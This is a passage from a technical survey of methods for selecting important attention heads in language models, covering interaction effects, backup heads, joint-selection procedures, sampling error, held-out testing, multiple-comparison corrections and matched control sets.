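Opposing heads can also make a good explanation look worse. Wang and colleagues compared their 26 heads with a "naive" circuit of 13, which had no backup or negative name movers and only some of the induction and duplicate-token heads. With everything else knocked out, the 13 heads came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, while the 26 heads fell 0.46 short. A researcher who added heads until the logit difference recovered could therefore have stopped at the smaller circuit. Wang and colleagues speculate that the negative name movers make the model's predictions less confident, which would limit its loss when it makes a mistake. A search for the heads that best restore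 the right answer would tend to leave them out.

### Two heads, either of which is enough

Suppose heads A and B both supply the right name, and the model needs only one of them. The metric is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Heads ablated | Metric | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 1 |

Both heads have an ablation score of zero, so a third head with a trivial effect of 0.01 outranks them. Any threshold above zero excludes them, even though removing both destroys the behaviour. With denoising, both heads get the maximum score if neither is working in the corrupted run. Top-2 selection then picks two heads that do the same job and may leave out a head that does a different one.

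Every score in this example is already exact, but the scores lack information about the pair, so more prompts or more precise scores would not help.

### The multi-head interaction formula

Vaidyanathan and colleagues give a general formula for the difference between the effect of a set and the sum of its heads' effects. Let $Y(S)$ be the target metric in a clean run where every head in the set $S$ has its output from the corrupted prompt, so that $Y(\varnothing)$ is the metric in the ordinary clean run. For a set $C$,

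$$Y(\varnothing) - Y(C) = \sum_{i \in C}\big[\,Y(\varnothing) - Y(\{i\})\,\big] + \sum_{\substack{T \subseteq C \\ |T| \ge 2}} \text{xINT}(T)$$

$$\text{xINT}(T) = -\sum_{R \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|R|}\, Y(R)$$

The first sum contains the individual noising scores. The second contains a cross-interaction for every pair, every triple and every larger group in the set. For two heads the definition reduces to

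$$\text{xINT}(A,B) = Y(\{A\}) + Y(\{B\}) - Y(\varnothing) - Y(\{A,B\})$$

In the example above, this is 1 + 1 − 1 − 0 = 1, which is the whole effect of removing the pair. If the model needed both heads, the result would be 0 + 0 − 1 − 0 = −1, because each individual score includes the full loss and their sum includes it twice. These signs are opposite to those of the single-head interaction effect, which was negative when either input was enough.

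IOI has cross-interactions of both signs. All 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head with a duplicate-token, induction or previous-token head have a negative cross-interaction, as low as −0.503. These heads work in series, so adding up their scores overstates their joint effect. The S-inhibition head L8H6 and the negative name mover L10H7 have a positive cross-interaction. Their individual scores, 1.21 and −1.25, almost cancel, but L10H7's score shrinks to −0.62 once L8H6 is ablated, so corrupting both lowers the logit difference by about 0.59.

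The formula is exact but impractical to compute in full, because 26 heads form 325 pairs and more than 67 million subsets of two or more. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore also applied it to two large groups, the 26 circuit heads and the other 118. They replaced head outputs at every position with the outputs from the three-name prompts and averaged over 1,000 prompt pairs.

| Heads ablated | Fall in logit difference |
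|---|---|
| The 26 circuit heads | 4.75 |
| The 118 other heads | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

Ablating every head did less damage than ablating the circuit alone, both on average and on 860 of the 1,000 pairs. The cross-interaction between the circuit and the other 118 heads is −2.52. Corrupting those 118 heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is ablated, because they then push the model towards the wrong name.

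A cumulative-effect curve therefore need not keep rising. The circuit has 129% of the effect of all the heads together, so a rule such as "keep heads until they account for 90% of the total" has no clear meaning here. The circuit also looks less faithful in this experiment, where corrupting the heads outside it reduced performance by 1.44, about three times the 0.46 that Wang and colleagues found with mean ablation. Their test also worked with individual head positions instead of whole heads, so the choice of replacement may not explain the entire difference.

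### Finding backup heads with group knockouts

A backup head takes over when another head stops working, so scoring it in an intact model can miss it. Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers while checking whether they had overlooked any copies of the ordinary ones:

1. They identified the three name movers by their direct effect on the logits.
2. They knocked out all three at once and saw that the model still did the task.
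3. They measured the direct effects of the remaining heads again, in the damaged model.
4. They kept the eight heads with the largest direct effects.

Four of the eight closely resemble name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, one mostly copies the first "John", and one seems to copy the subject of the last clause. Wang and colleagues suggest that backup heads arise from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, but they did not test this.

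The last step selects heads with a large effect after the knockout, whether or not the knockout increased it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the change itself, using total noising effects instead of direct ones. Three of the eight (L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0) barely changed, so they may have been contributing all along. Others changed a great deal:

| Head | Group | Score with name movers intact | Score with name movers ablated |
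|---|---|---|---|
| L10H2 | Backup name mover | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| L11H2 | Backup name mover | −0.36 | 0.24 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.25 | 0.27 |

The knockout turned the strongest opposing head into a helpful one, so a label such as "opposes the behaviour" can depend on which other heads are working.

Group knockouts require a good guess about which heads to remove together. GPT-2 small has 487,344 groups of three heads, and Wang and colleagues could pick the right one without searching because they already knew what the name movers did.

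They also used knockouts to test whether the finished circuit was complete. If it contains everything the model uses, removing any subset $K$ of its heads from both the circuit and the full model should leave the two performing about equally well. Removing random subsets or whole groups of heads revealed only small differences, but a greedy search for the worst subset found differences of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The circuit therefore lacks something the model uses, even with the backup heads included.

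### Procedures that score sets jointly

Searching every set of heads is infeasible, since there are about $3 \times 10^{28}$ ways to choose 26 heads from 144. Four recent procedures avoid this search in different ways. Greedy-Gnorm (Guo and Sheridan) re-scores the heads after each removal. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (Li, Khargonekar and Shen, 2026) builds a set greedily using balanced utility causal selection (BUC). *K-MSHC* (Chowdhary, Chin and Chakrabarty, 2025) searches for a minimum sufficient set, and *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) trains an adjustable gate for every head.

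| Procedure | Input | Objective | Cost | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy-Gnorm | Sentences for a trained model | Remove the head with the lowest current gradient score | A new gradient computation over the data for every head removed | A pruning budget or an accuracy limit |
| BUC | Two groups of prompts that give different values of the target metric | Find heads that remove the difference when ablated and reproduce it when patched | Up to 702 candidate heads and sets | Two score thresholds, or 12 heads |
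| K-MSHC | Labelled correct and incorrect examples | Find a small set in which any K heads restore performance | Ten candidate sets per round, after a search over layers | Subsets have shrunk to K heads and the worst one sampled passes |
| Causal head gating | Prompts with target text | Predict the target text while opening or closing as many gates as possible | Minutes of gradient-based fitting, even with billions of parameters | None for set size; the paper counts scores of at least 0.5 |

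#### Re-scoring after each removal

Re-scoring handles the two-head example. Suppose a researcher repeatedly removes the head whose ablation does the least damage, re-scoring the remaining heads each time. A and B both start at zero, so the researcher removes one of them early. The other then scores 1 and stays. A researcher who scored the heads only once would have discarded both.

However, it is arbitrary which of the two heads remains, and a small change in the data could swap them. Re-scoring can produce a good set without identifying every head that can perform the same function. Greedy-Gnorm ranks heads by a product of gradient norms instead of the measured effect of removing them, so the remaining head's score may not rise as clearly as it does here.

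Guo and Sheridan's published algorithm removes heads one at a time until none are left, recording accuracy after each removal. This gives a complete removal order, and the user can choose where to stop. A model with 144 heads requires 144 rounds of gradient computation, compared with one for a fixed ranking.

#### Greedy search with removal and recovery tests

BUC starts from a difference between two groups of prompts. In the main experiment, each prompt contains a mix of 200 Bs and Cs, followed by 50 As. One group has 150 Bs and the other has 50. The target metric is the logit of "various" minus the logit of "successful". The number of Bs shifts the model's preference between these words, though neither is a correct answer. Li and colleagues call this shift, $\Delta$, the count effect and look for the heads responsible for it.

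They score a set $H$ in two ways. The removal score is the share of the count effect that disappears when the set is zero-ablated at the last position:

$$\text{removal} = 1 - \frac{|\Delta_{\text{ablated}}(H)|}{|\Delta|}$$

For the recovery score, they replace the heads' outputs with their averages from the other group of prompts and measure the resulting shift $\Gamma$ in the metric:

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{|\Delta - \Gamma(H)|}{|\Delta|}$$

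They compute this in both directions and take the mean. If the count effect is 2.0 and ablation reduces it to 0.5, the removal score is 0.75. A patch that shifts the metric by 1.6 has a recovery score of 0.8, and so does one that shifts it by 2.4, because both miss 2.0 by 0.4. The joint score is the average of the removal and recovery scores.

Using both tests makes sense, because removal and recovery can miss different heads. The search has three stages, here with the numbers for Pythia-410M, a language model with 384 heads:

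1. Rank all heads by how much their direct contribution to the logits differs between the two groups of prompts, and keep 192.
2. Compute the joint score of each of these heads separately, and keep the best 48.
3. Start with an empty set and repeatedly add the head that gives the enlarged set the highest joint score, up to 12 heads.

The third stage tests at most 48 + 47 + … + 37 = 510 sets, whereas an exhaustive search would compare about 70 billion sets of 12. In the paper's higher-precision runs, the rule selects the first set with a removal score of at least 0.85 and a recovery score of at least 0.70. If no set qualifies, it returns all 12 heads and flags the failure. The set sizes in the main experiment are consistent with the same rule.

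The removal scores along the greedy path form a cumulative-effect curve for each way of ordering the symbols:

| Order of symbols | 1 head | 2 heads | 3 heads | 6 heads | 12 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Bs first | 0.906 | 0.908 | 0.910 | 0.915 | 0.920 |
| All Cs first | 0.142 | 0.285 | 0.371 | 0.541 | 0.655 |
| Alternating | 0.465 | 0.781 | 0.916 | 0.924 | 0.931 |
| Random | 0.254 | 0.448 | 0.612 | 0.841 | 0.892 |

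A fixed k would suit these cases badly, because one head is enough when the Bs come first but 12 are too few when the Cs come first. The one-head result is less impressive than it looks, since the count effect was only 0.239 in that order, compared with 1.965 when the Cs came first.

The weight given to each test also affects the selection. The mean Jaccard index with the balanced sets was 0.58 for sets chosen using only the removal test and 0.65 for sets chosen using only the recovery test.

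Li and colleagues compared BUC with taking the same number of heads from the top of the first-stage ranking. When the Bs came first, the two methods had the same joint score. In the other three orders, BUC's recovery was 0.083 to 0.111 higher, but its removal was 0.018 to 0.049 lower. Both methods passed the two thresholds in the same three orders and failed when the Cs came first. In all four orders, BUC had a higher joint score than a ranking by single-head patching.

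Li and colleagues acknowledge that these comparisons don't show that greedy search is responsible for the improvement. BUC also optimises a different objective from the simpler methods. To isolate the effect of the search, they would have to rank the 48 candidates by their individual joint scores and compare the top k with the greedy set of the same size, which they did not do. The sets were also matched only by size, not by computation, so the results don't show whether the extra computation is worthwhile.

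They did compare greedy search with exhaustive search in pools of eight heads, where the greedy set's joint score was at most 0.043 below the best possible, but a plain ranking might have come close too. Their theoretical guarantee doesn't settle this either, because it applies to a related score and assumes that adding a head never makes a set worse. Of the additions they tested, 17% to 31% lowered the joint score that BUC uses.

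The early stages can also miss heads that matter. The first stage ranks heads by their direct contributions to the logits, so it could drop a head that works like an S-inhibition head before anyone tests it. The second stage could drop two heads that have an effect only together.

#### Minimum sufficient sets

Chowdhary and colleagues build redundancy into their definition. They look for the smallest set $H$ such that, after removing $H$ from the model, restoring any $K$ of its heads brings performance back above a threshold:

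$$\text{threshold} = S_{\text{base}} + \epsilon\,(S_{\text{full}} - S_{\text{base}})$$

$S_{\text{full}}$ is the full model's score and $S_{\text{base}}$ is the score with the candidate heads removed. With $K = 1$, the pair A and B qualifies because restoring either head is enough.

Any set of exactly $K$ heads meets this condition as literally stated, since restoring all $K$ gives back the full model. The definition must also require that the model performs badly without the set, a property Chowdhary and colleagues list separately.

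The search first removes the heads in five neighbouring layers at a time and keeps the layers where this does the most damage. It then draws ten random subsets, each containing half of the remaining candidates, restores each in turn and finds the worst. If that subset passes the threshold, the search halves the subset size. Otherwise it discards every head in the subset and draws again.

Discarding a whole subset is risky for heads that work together. If the behaviour needs both head A and head B, a subset with A but not B may fail, and the search will then discard A. The final claim about "any K heads" also rests on a small sample. A set of 20 heads has 184,756 subsets of ten, and the search draws only ten of these subsets per round.

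"Sufficient" is a weaker condition here than it sounds. Chowdhary and colleagues use $K = 10$ and $\epsilon = 0.25$ in their experiments on Google's Gemma-9B, so a set has to restore only a quarter of the lost performance. If the full model scores 0.95 and the baseline 0.55, the threshold is 0.65. The score is also the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on at most five dimensions of the final layer's state, rather than the accuracy of the model's own answers. A head can therefore qualify by keeping correct and incorrect examples separable even if the model doesn't use that difference.

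#### Learned gates

Nam and colleagues adjust all the heads at once. They multiply the output of each head $h$ by a gate $G_h$ between 0 and 1, freeze the model's weights and train only the gates. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(G) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x; G) \;-\; \lambda \sum_h \sigma^{-1}(G_h)$$

The first term rewards accurate prediction of the target text $y$. In the second term, $\sigma^{-1}$ is a clipped inverse sigmoid, which increases with the gate, so a positive $\lambda$ pushes gates open and a negative $\lambda$ pushes them closed.

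Nam and colleagues first fit the gates with $\lambda = 0$. From that starting point they train the gates twice more, once pushing them open to get $G^+$ and once pushing them closed to get $G^-$. The gate should stay open in $G^-$ for a head that matters, and stay closed in $G^+$ for a harmful head.

| Role | $G^+$ | $G^-$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | High | High | $G^-$ |
| Interfering | Low | Low | $1 - G^+$ |
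| Irrelevant | High | Low | $G^+(1 - G^-)$ |

For example, a head with $G^+ = 0.95$ and $G^- = 0.10$ scores 0.10 for facilitation, 0.05 for interference and 0.855 for irrelevance. Interference is a separate category for opposing heads, so there is no need to choose between signed and absolute scores.

If heads A and B can replace each other, the pressure to close gates can shut one of them without hurting performance, as long as the other stays open. The open head then looks facilitating and the closed one irrelevant, although they are equally capable. Nam and colleagues advise fitting the gates several times because a head's role can vary between runs. To compare the gates with activation patching, they used each head's highest facilitation score over 10 or 20 fits. The heads selected by patching scored clearly higher than the rest.

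The selected sets can be much larger than a typical top-20 list. In four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, about a quarter of heads had facilitation scores of at least 0.5 on syntax and commonsense questions, and 52.6% did on mathematics. Nam and colleagues suggest that mathematics needs more heads because the problems are more complex. The target text for the mathematics problems also includes worked reasoning and mathematical notation, so some of these heads may contribute more to writing out a solution than to finding it.

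A contrastive version tries to separate such contributions by training one set of gates to preserve performance on one form of a task while destroying it on another. Nam and colleagues used six tasks involving words, such as giving a word's antonym, and presented each task either as ten examples or as an instruction with one example. They trained the gates on five tasks and tested them on the sixth.

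Training the gates to suppress learning from examples reduced accuracy on the example-based form of the held-out task to zero, while accuracy on the instruction form stayed largely intact in three of the six tasks. Training them to suppress instructions instead left accuracy on the example-based form largely intact in four. The separation was uneven for the task of turning singular words into plurals, where suppressing instructions lowered accuracy with examples only from 98% to 92%, but suppressing examples lowered accuracy with instructions from 98% to 21%.

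## Selecting heads from few examples: sampling error, inflated effects and controls

The redundant pair of heads in the last section was a problem even with exact scores. In practice, researchers estimate each head's score from a limited number of prompts, and a different sample would give a somewhat different score. Selecting the highest-scoring heads therefore favours those whose scores came out too high by chance.

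### The standard error of a head score

Let $d_{h,i}$ be the effect of head $h$ on prompt $i$, for example the fall in the logit difference after ablation. The head score is the mean over $n$ prompts. Its standard error measures how much this mean typically varies from one sample of $n$ prompts to another:

$$s_h = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_{h,i}, \qquad \text{SE}(s_h) = \frac{\sigma_h}{\sqrt{n}}$$

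Here $\sigma_h$ is the standard deviation of the head's effect across prompts. Halving the standard error takes four times as many prompts. For most of the IOI heads, the standard deviation of the denoising effect was larger than the absolute value of its mean. Even if they were equal, 20 prompts would give a 95% interval from about 56% to 144% of the mean.

A ranking depends on differences between scores, and researchers normally score all heads on the same prompts. Suppose head A has effects of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 on three prompts, and head B has effects of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.0. Each score has a standard error of 0.23, which seems to make a gap of 0.1 meaningless. But A beats B by exactly 0.1 on every prompt. The right calculation takes the difference on each prompt and then finds the standard error of the mean difference:

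$$\text{SE}(s_A - s_B) = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B}{n}}$$

In this formula, $\rho$ is the correlation between the two heads' effects across prompts. The order of the heads is more certain than it looks from their separate error bars if $\rho$ is positive, and less certain if $\rho$ is negative. The correlation might be negative for a head and its backup if one contributes more on the prompts where the other contributes less.

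### A constructed example

In this invented example, a model the size of GPT-2 small has 144 heads. Of these, 134 are inert (their true effect is zero), and the other ten have true effects of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and so on up to 0.50. Every head's effect has a standard deviation of 0.5 across prompts, and the errors are normal and independent between heads. A researcher keeps the ten heads with the highest scores.

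| | 20 prompts | 500 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of a head score | 0.112 | 0.022 |
| Chance of ranking the 0.25 head above the 0.30 head | 38% | 6% |
| Expected highest score among the inert heads | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| Inert heads in the top ten, on average | 3.8 | 0.7 |
| Average score of the top ten | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Average true effect of the top ten | 0.22 | 0.27 |

The second row follows from the formula for paired differences. With $\rho = 0$ and 20 prompts, the standard error of the difference is $0.5\sqrt{2/20} = 0.158$. The true gap of 0.05 is 0.32 standard errors, and a normal variable falls at least that far below its mean 38% of the time. If the correlation between the two heads were 0.8, this probability would be 24%.

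The third row uses the expected maximum of 134 independent standard normal variables, which is about 2.6. Multiplying this by 0.112 gives 0.29, so the inert head with the largest estimated effect looks about as important as a head with a true effect of 0.30.

Three problems follow from these numbers. The first is that heads near the cutoff change places easily. With 20 prompts, the cutoff for the top ten falls at a score of about 0.21. The head with a true effect of 0.50 makes the list 99% of the time, but the head at 0.20 makes it only 45% of the time. Two researchers with different prompts would probably agree on the strongest heads and disagree about many of the rest. The next section reports how much real selections overlap. More prompts help, but reducing the chance of ranking two heads in the wrong order to 5% takes about 540 prompts if their true effects differ by 0.05, and about 13,500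 if they differ by 0.01.

The measured effects of selected heads also shrink on new prompts. With 20 prompts, the top ten heads have an average score of 0.34 but an average true effect of only 0.22, so repeating the experiment on the same heads with new prompts would give an effect about a third smaller on average. This happens because a head is more likely to reach the top ten when its sampling error is positive, while the errors on new prompts average zero.

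Finally, about four of the ten heads on the list are false discoveries, meaning they are inert. These heads have an average score of 0.26, and they can't be distinguished by score from heads with a true effect of that size.

### Why the selection prompts hide all this

Suppose each of the 144 heads had a true average effect of zero. With 20 prompts, the top ten would still have an average score of about 0.21. If the effects add up, ablating all ten together on the same prompts would lower the target metric by about 2.1, while ablating ten random heads would lower it by about zero. The selection would look clearly successful even though it had picked out only noise.

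Testing heads on the prompts used to select them reuses the sampling errors that got them selected. The effects have the same sizes and ranking as before, so inert heads still appear to work. Comparing the selected set with random heads doesn't correct for this, because the random heads were not selected for errors that inflated their effects on these prompts.

### Separate prompts for selection and testing

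The basic remedy is to select heads on one set of prompts, fix the list, and measure the heads' effect on another set. Researchers have to split the prompts before looking at any scores. If they use the test prompts to choose k, the ablation method or the target metric, those prompts become selection prompts too, and the final estimate needs a third set.

Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, use such a design to study a temporary failure early in training. For a while, Pythia language models learn to prefer the repeated name in IOI prompts to the correct one. At its worst point, the official model with 160 million parameters picks the correct name only 31.7% of the time. Dahiya and Blondin looked for heads that cause the mistake in three official models and one they trained separately:

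1. On a selection set, they replaced the output of each head in turn. They kept a head if the replacement raised both the probability of the correct name and its logit margin over two competitors, the repeated name and an unrelated third name.
2. They ranked the surviving heads on separate validation prompts and froze the set.
3. They computed each frozen head's average output on prompts without a repeated name.
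4. They replaced the outputs of all the frozen heads with these averages on evaluation prompts whose names and templates had played no part in the earlier steps.

The replacement raised the logit difference in all four models, by 0.180 to 0.804, and every 95% interval was above zero. Because the evaluation prompts didn't influence the selection, chance errors in the first two steps can't explain this result.

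This evidence supports the set of heads as a whole more than each head in it. The first step used only the sign of each change, so a head with no true effect would pass each of the two checks about half the time. In the official 160M model, 21 of 144 heads passed that step and the frozen set also contained 21, so validation reordered the heads without removing any, and some of them may have no effect.

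In the same paper, Dahiya and Blondin measured one head's effect on the prompts they had used to select it. To find a head that suppresses the repeated name in the fully trained 160M model, they replaced each head individually and chose L8H9, which caused the largest drop in logit difference, from 3.79 to 1.13. They call this effect "selection-conditioned" and don't count it as independent evidence. An effect this large is unlikely to be mostly noise, but the measured drop of 2.66 may be somewhat too high. They also tested the head by copying its fully trained weights into the early model, which moved the logit difference from −0.753 to +0.849.

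*ObserverBench* (Erramilli, 2026) divides prompts into more banks. The benchmark tests whether estimates of a model's internal state lead to good decisions about interventions. One of its tasks needed a set of heads that copy information in Qwen2.5-7B. Each prompt contains three pairs, such as "A red, B blue, C green", and later repeats one of the letters. The model should then favour the matching colour. Erramilli assigned 3,072 prompts to banks before scoring any of them, and 1,536 remained after an eligibility check. Separate banks were used for computing average outputs, finding candidate heads, choosing among them, confirming the choice and running later tests.

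Erramilli ranked all 784 heads by their attention to the right answer, ablated the top 32 individually on a second set of prompts, and chose eight, with at most two from any layer. On 256 confirmation prompts, ablating the eight together lowered the model's preference for the right answer by 3.45, compared with 0.17 for eight control heads.

Erramilli chose the eight heads by the lower bound of a bootstrap interval instead of the mean effect. Bootstrapping involves resampling the original prompts with replacement many times and recomputing the score on each resample. The lower bound is a low percentile of the resulting scores. If head A scores 0.40 with a standard error of 0.15 and head B scores 0.30 with a standard error of 0.05, their one-sided 95% lower bounds are about 0.15 and 0.22, so B ranks higher. This guards against selecting heads with erratic effects. It would not change the ranking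 in the constructed example, where every head has the same standard error, because the same amount would be subtracted from each score.

Separate banks protect a result only if the code keeps them separate. A related GPT-2 experiment was supposed to use one fixed intervention for all prompts, but an audit found that Erramilli's evaluation metric had used information about the outcome to choose a different one for each prompt. Erramilli corrected the metric before opening the validation or test results.

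### Cross-fitting

A single split wastes data when prompts are scarce. With 40 prompts, a researcher who selects on 20 and tests on 20 uses only half of them for each job. Cross-fitting uses every prompt for both jobs, but never tests a set on the prompts that selected it:

1. Divide the prompts at random into two halves, A and B.
2. Select heads on A and measure the effect of that set on B.
3. Select heads again on B and measure the effect of the new set on A.
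4. Average the two effects.

In the constructed example, selecting on either half would give ten heads with an average score of about 0.34 on that half. On the other half, the same heads would average about 0.22, which matches the true effect. With five parts instead of two, the researcher selects on 32 prompts and tests on the remaining eight, once for each part.

The two halves may select different heads, so the averaged effect describes the selection procedure rather than any single list. To get a final list, a researcher can run the procedure on all 40 prompts. The cross-fitted estimate will usually be slightly too low for that list, because selection on 40 prompts is more accurate than selection on 20. The two effects in step 4 are also not fully independent, because each half of the data contributes to both.

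Heads selected by their attention patterns should also be chosen on different data from the data used to analyse them. In *Counting on Thinking*, Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026) showed language models a sequence of letters, one per turn, and asked which of two target letters had occurred more often. They measured where the model attends when it answers, using heads that respond selectively to the letters. They chose these heads on separate blocks of conversations, because chance patterns could have influenced the result if the same conversations had been used for both selection and analysis. They used the same heads whether the model answered directly or reasoned first, and in both cases attention to the original letters was concentrated at the ends of the sequence. This result describes attention patterns and does not establish causal importance.

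### Correcting for many comparisons

A researcher could also keep every head whose effect is statistically significant. At a threshold of p < 0.05, each inert head has a 5% chance of passing, so 134 inert heads produce 6.7 false discoveries on average.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 144 heads it becomes 0.05/144, or about 0.00035, which keeps the chance of even one false discovery below 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of false discoveries in the list to a chosen level $q$. The researcher sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which

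$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

and keeps the first $k$ heads. The table gives approximate averages for the constructed example, using one-sided tests and treating the standard deviation as known.

| Rule | 20 prompts: real heads | 20 prompts: inert heads | 500 prompts: real heads | 500 prompts: inert heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten highest scores | 6.2 | 3.8 | 9.3 | 0.7 |
| p < 0.05, uncorrected | 6.7 | 6.7 | 9.7 | 6.7 |
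| Benjamini–Hochberg, q = 10% | 4.5 | 0.5 | 9.4 | 1.0 |
| Bonferroni, 5% | 3.0 | 0.05 | 9.0 | 0.05 |

With 20 prompts, half the heads on the uncorrected list are inert. Collecting more prompts doesn't remove them, because an inert head has a 5% chance of passing the test at any sample size. Bonferroni correction removes nearly all the inert heads but also misses seven of the ten real ones. That is a serious problem for an explanation that is supposed to be complete, though it may be acceptable to someone who plans to study each selected head in detail. With 500 prompts, the correction misses few, if any, real heads.

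Effects are still inflated after correction, and a stricter threshold inflates them more. With 20 prompts, a head must score at least 0.38 to pass Bonferroni. The head with a true effect of 0.30 passes about a quarter of the time, with an average score of about 0.44 when it does. The researcher would be right that the head matters but would overestimate its effect by almost half, and would still need new prompts to estimate it without this bias.

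The number of tests should include every analysis that could have put a head on the list. If a researcher tests 144 heads with two target metrics and three kinds of ablation, and keeps any head that passes once, there are 864 tests. A claim about a set of heads as a whole can be tested once on new prompts, after the set is frozen, without correcting for the number of heads searched earlier. This is another advantage of a separate test set.

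### Random and matched control sets

If removing the selected heads lowers performance on new prompts, those heads have some effect, but removing the same number of other heads might do similar damage. Researchers therefore compare the selected set with control sets of the same size.

The simplest controls are random heads. In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) studied how a language model's internal representation of true and false changes when a prompt tells it to lie. They patched average head outputs from lying runs into honest runs, ranked the heads by their effect on the answer, and then patched up to 30 of the top heads together. A handful recovered most of the behavioural effect, while equal numbers of random heads did almost nothing, so patching just any few heads does not make the model lie. But the heads with large individual effects were in the middle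 layers, and the random heads were matched only in number, not by layer, so this control does not rule out a similar effect from other middle-layer heads.

Matching control heads to the selected heads by layer can matter a lot. Suppose every head in layers 7 to 11 of a 12-layer model has an effect of 0.1 and every earlier head has none. A method that picks ten heads at random from those five layers gets a total effect of 1.0, while ten heads drawn at random from the whole model average 0.42. The method therefore looks more than twice as good as chance, although it has no information about individual heads. Controls with the same number of heads in each layer as the selected set would also average 1.0.

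*When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* (Li, Tai and colleagues, 2026) uses layer-matched controls for a different kind of selection. The method selects heads whose attention pattern varies little between inputs and replaces it with a fixed average pattern halfway through training, which saves computation. In a model with 124 million parameters, freezing a quarter of the heads slightly worsened predictions. Freezing random heads, with the same number in each layer, worsened them nearly twice as much, so the method's advantage did not come only from choosing suitable layers. The method identifies heads whose attention can be fixed, which does not mean that those heads can be removed.

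Control heads can also be chosen to behave like the selected heads. Dahiya and Blondin built 200 control sets for the heads that favour the repeated name. For each selected head, they looked for unselected heads in the same layer with similar values on six properties. Three were the attention from the last position to the first mention of the repeated name, to its second mention, and to the correct name. The others were the size of the head's output, its direct contribution to the repeated name's logit, and how strongly its value vector depended on which name came first. They ran the same replacement on every set, using the same held-out prompts. The table shows how much the replacement improved each measure.

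| Model and measure | Selected set | Range of 200 control sets | Empirical p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official 160M, logit difference | 1.092 | −0.023 to 0.056 | 0.005 |
| Official 160M, three-name margin | 0.410 | −0.023 to 0.054 | 0.005 |
| Separately trained 160M, logit difference | 0.319 | −0.007 to 0.316 | 0.005 |
| Separately trained 160M, three-name margin | 0.240 | −0.016 to 0.250 | 0.015 |

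If $b$ of $N$ control sets do at least as well as the selected one, the usual p-value is

$$p = \frac{b + 1}{N + 1}$$

With 200 controls, the smallest possible p-value is 1/201, or 0.005. The first and third rows have the same p-value, but the selected set has about 20 times the effect of the best control in the official model and exceeds it by only 0.003 in the separately trained model. On the three-name margin, the p-value of 0.015 means that two controls did at least as well as the selected set, and at least one of them did better. The range of control effects, which Dahiya and Blondin report, is therefore more informative than the p-value alone.

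The 200 control sets must share many heads, because the 21 selected heads in the official model come from ten layers, and only 99 unselected heads remain in those layers to draw from. The p-value reflects the selected set's rank among these particular controls.

The explanations a control can rule out depend on which properties are matched. Erramilli paired each of the eight selected Qwen heads with one from the same layer that showed little copying attention. The large difference in effect shows that the selected heads matter more than heads without the attention pattern, but not whether they matter more than other heads that have it. Dahiya and Blondin matched attention directly, so their result in the official model is stronger evidence that resemblance in attention isn't enough. Matching controls to the selected heads on ablation effect would go too far, because it would erase any difference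 by design.

### Formal tests of a circuit

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turn comparisons with controls into a set of statistical tests and apply these to six published circuits, including the one for IOI. Their circuits are made up of edges (connections between components), so the results don't show whether any individual head belongs in a list, but the same reasoning applies to sets of heads.

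The sufficiency test checks whether a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour better than at least 90% of random circuits. It compares the published circuit with 100 random ones. A circuit that beats exactly 90% of all random circuits would win 96 or more of these comparisons only 2.4% of the time, so the published circuit needs at least 96 wins to pass at the 5% level.

The comparison is harder to pass when the random circuits are larger. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits outperformed random circuits that contained 90% of the full model's edges. This is strong evidence that their performance is not due to luck, although random circuits are easy to outperform if most of them are missing an essential connection.

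Shi and colleagues also test for unnecessary edges. To estimate how much the output changes when they remove an edge that doesn't matter, they repeatedly add a random path to the circuit and then remove one edge from that path. An edge of the original circuit counts as unnecessary if removing it has no more effect than most of these removals, after a Bonferroni correction for the number of edges tested. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits both failed this test. About 20% of the edges in the IOI circuit and 50% in the Greater-Than circuit could be removed with little loss of faithfulness to the full model.

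A researcher could build a similar test for heads by adding random heads to a selected set and measuring the effect of removing them. This would show how much a head must contribute to stand out from a randomly added one. As with the edge test, most of the random additions must be irrelevant, which is less plausible if many heads each contribute a little.

Some of the tests count a circuit as passing when they find no significant difference. To test independence, Shi and colleagues remove the circuit and check whether the remaining model's performance on each example is still related to the full model's. The circuit passes if they detect no relation. Only one of the four circuits from trained models passed, a circuit for repeating earlier text (p = 0.669). Its dataset contained 40 text sequences, so a modest relation could have gone unnoticed. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't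 study how often these tests miss a real difference. Such tests are easier to pass with few examples, so they wrongly reward small datasets.

### What held-out prompts cannot fix

Splitting prompts at random into selection and test sets removes the advantage of heads that scored well by chance, but not a flaw that both sets share. Suppose the correct name comes first in every IOI prompt. A head that always copies the first name then scores equally high on the selection and test prompts, even if the test prompts use entirely new names. Adding more prompts of this kind makes the wrong conclusion look more certain. The researcher has to vary the order of the names, as Dahiya and Blondin do within every template.

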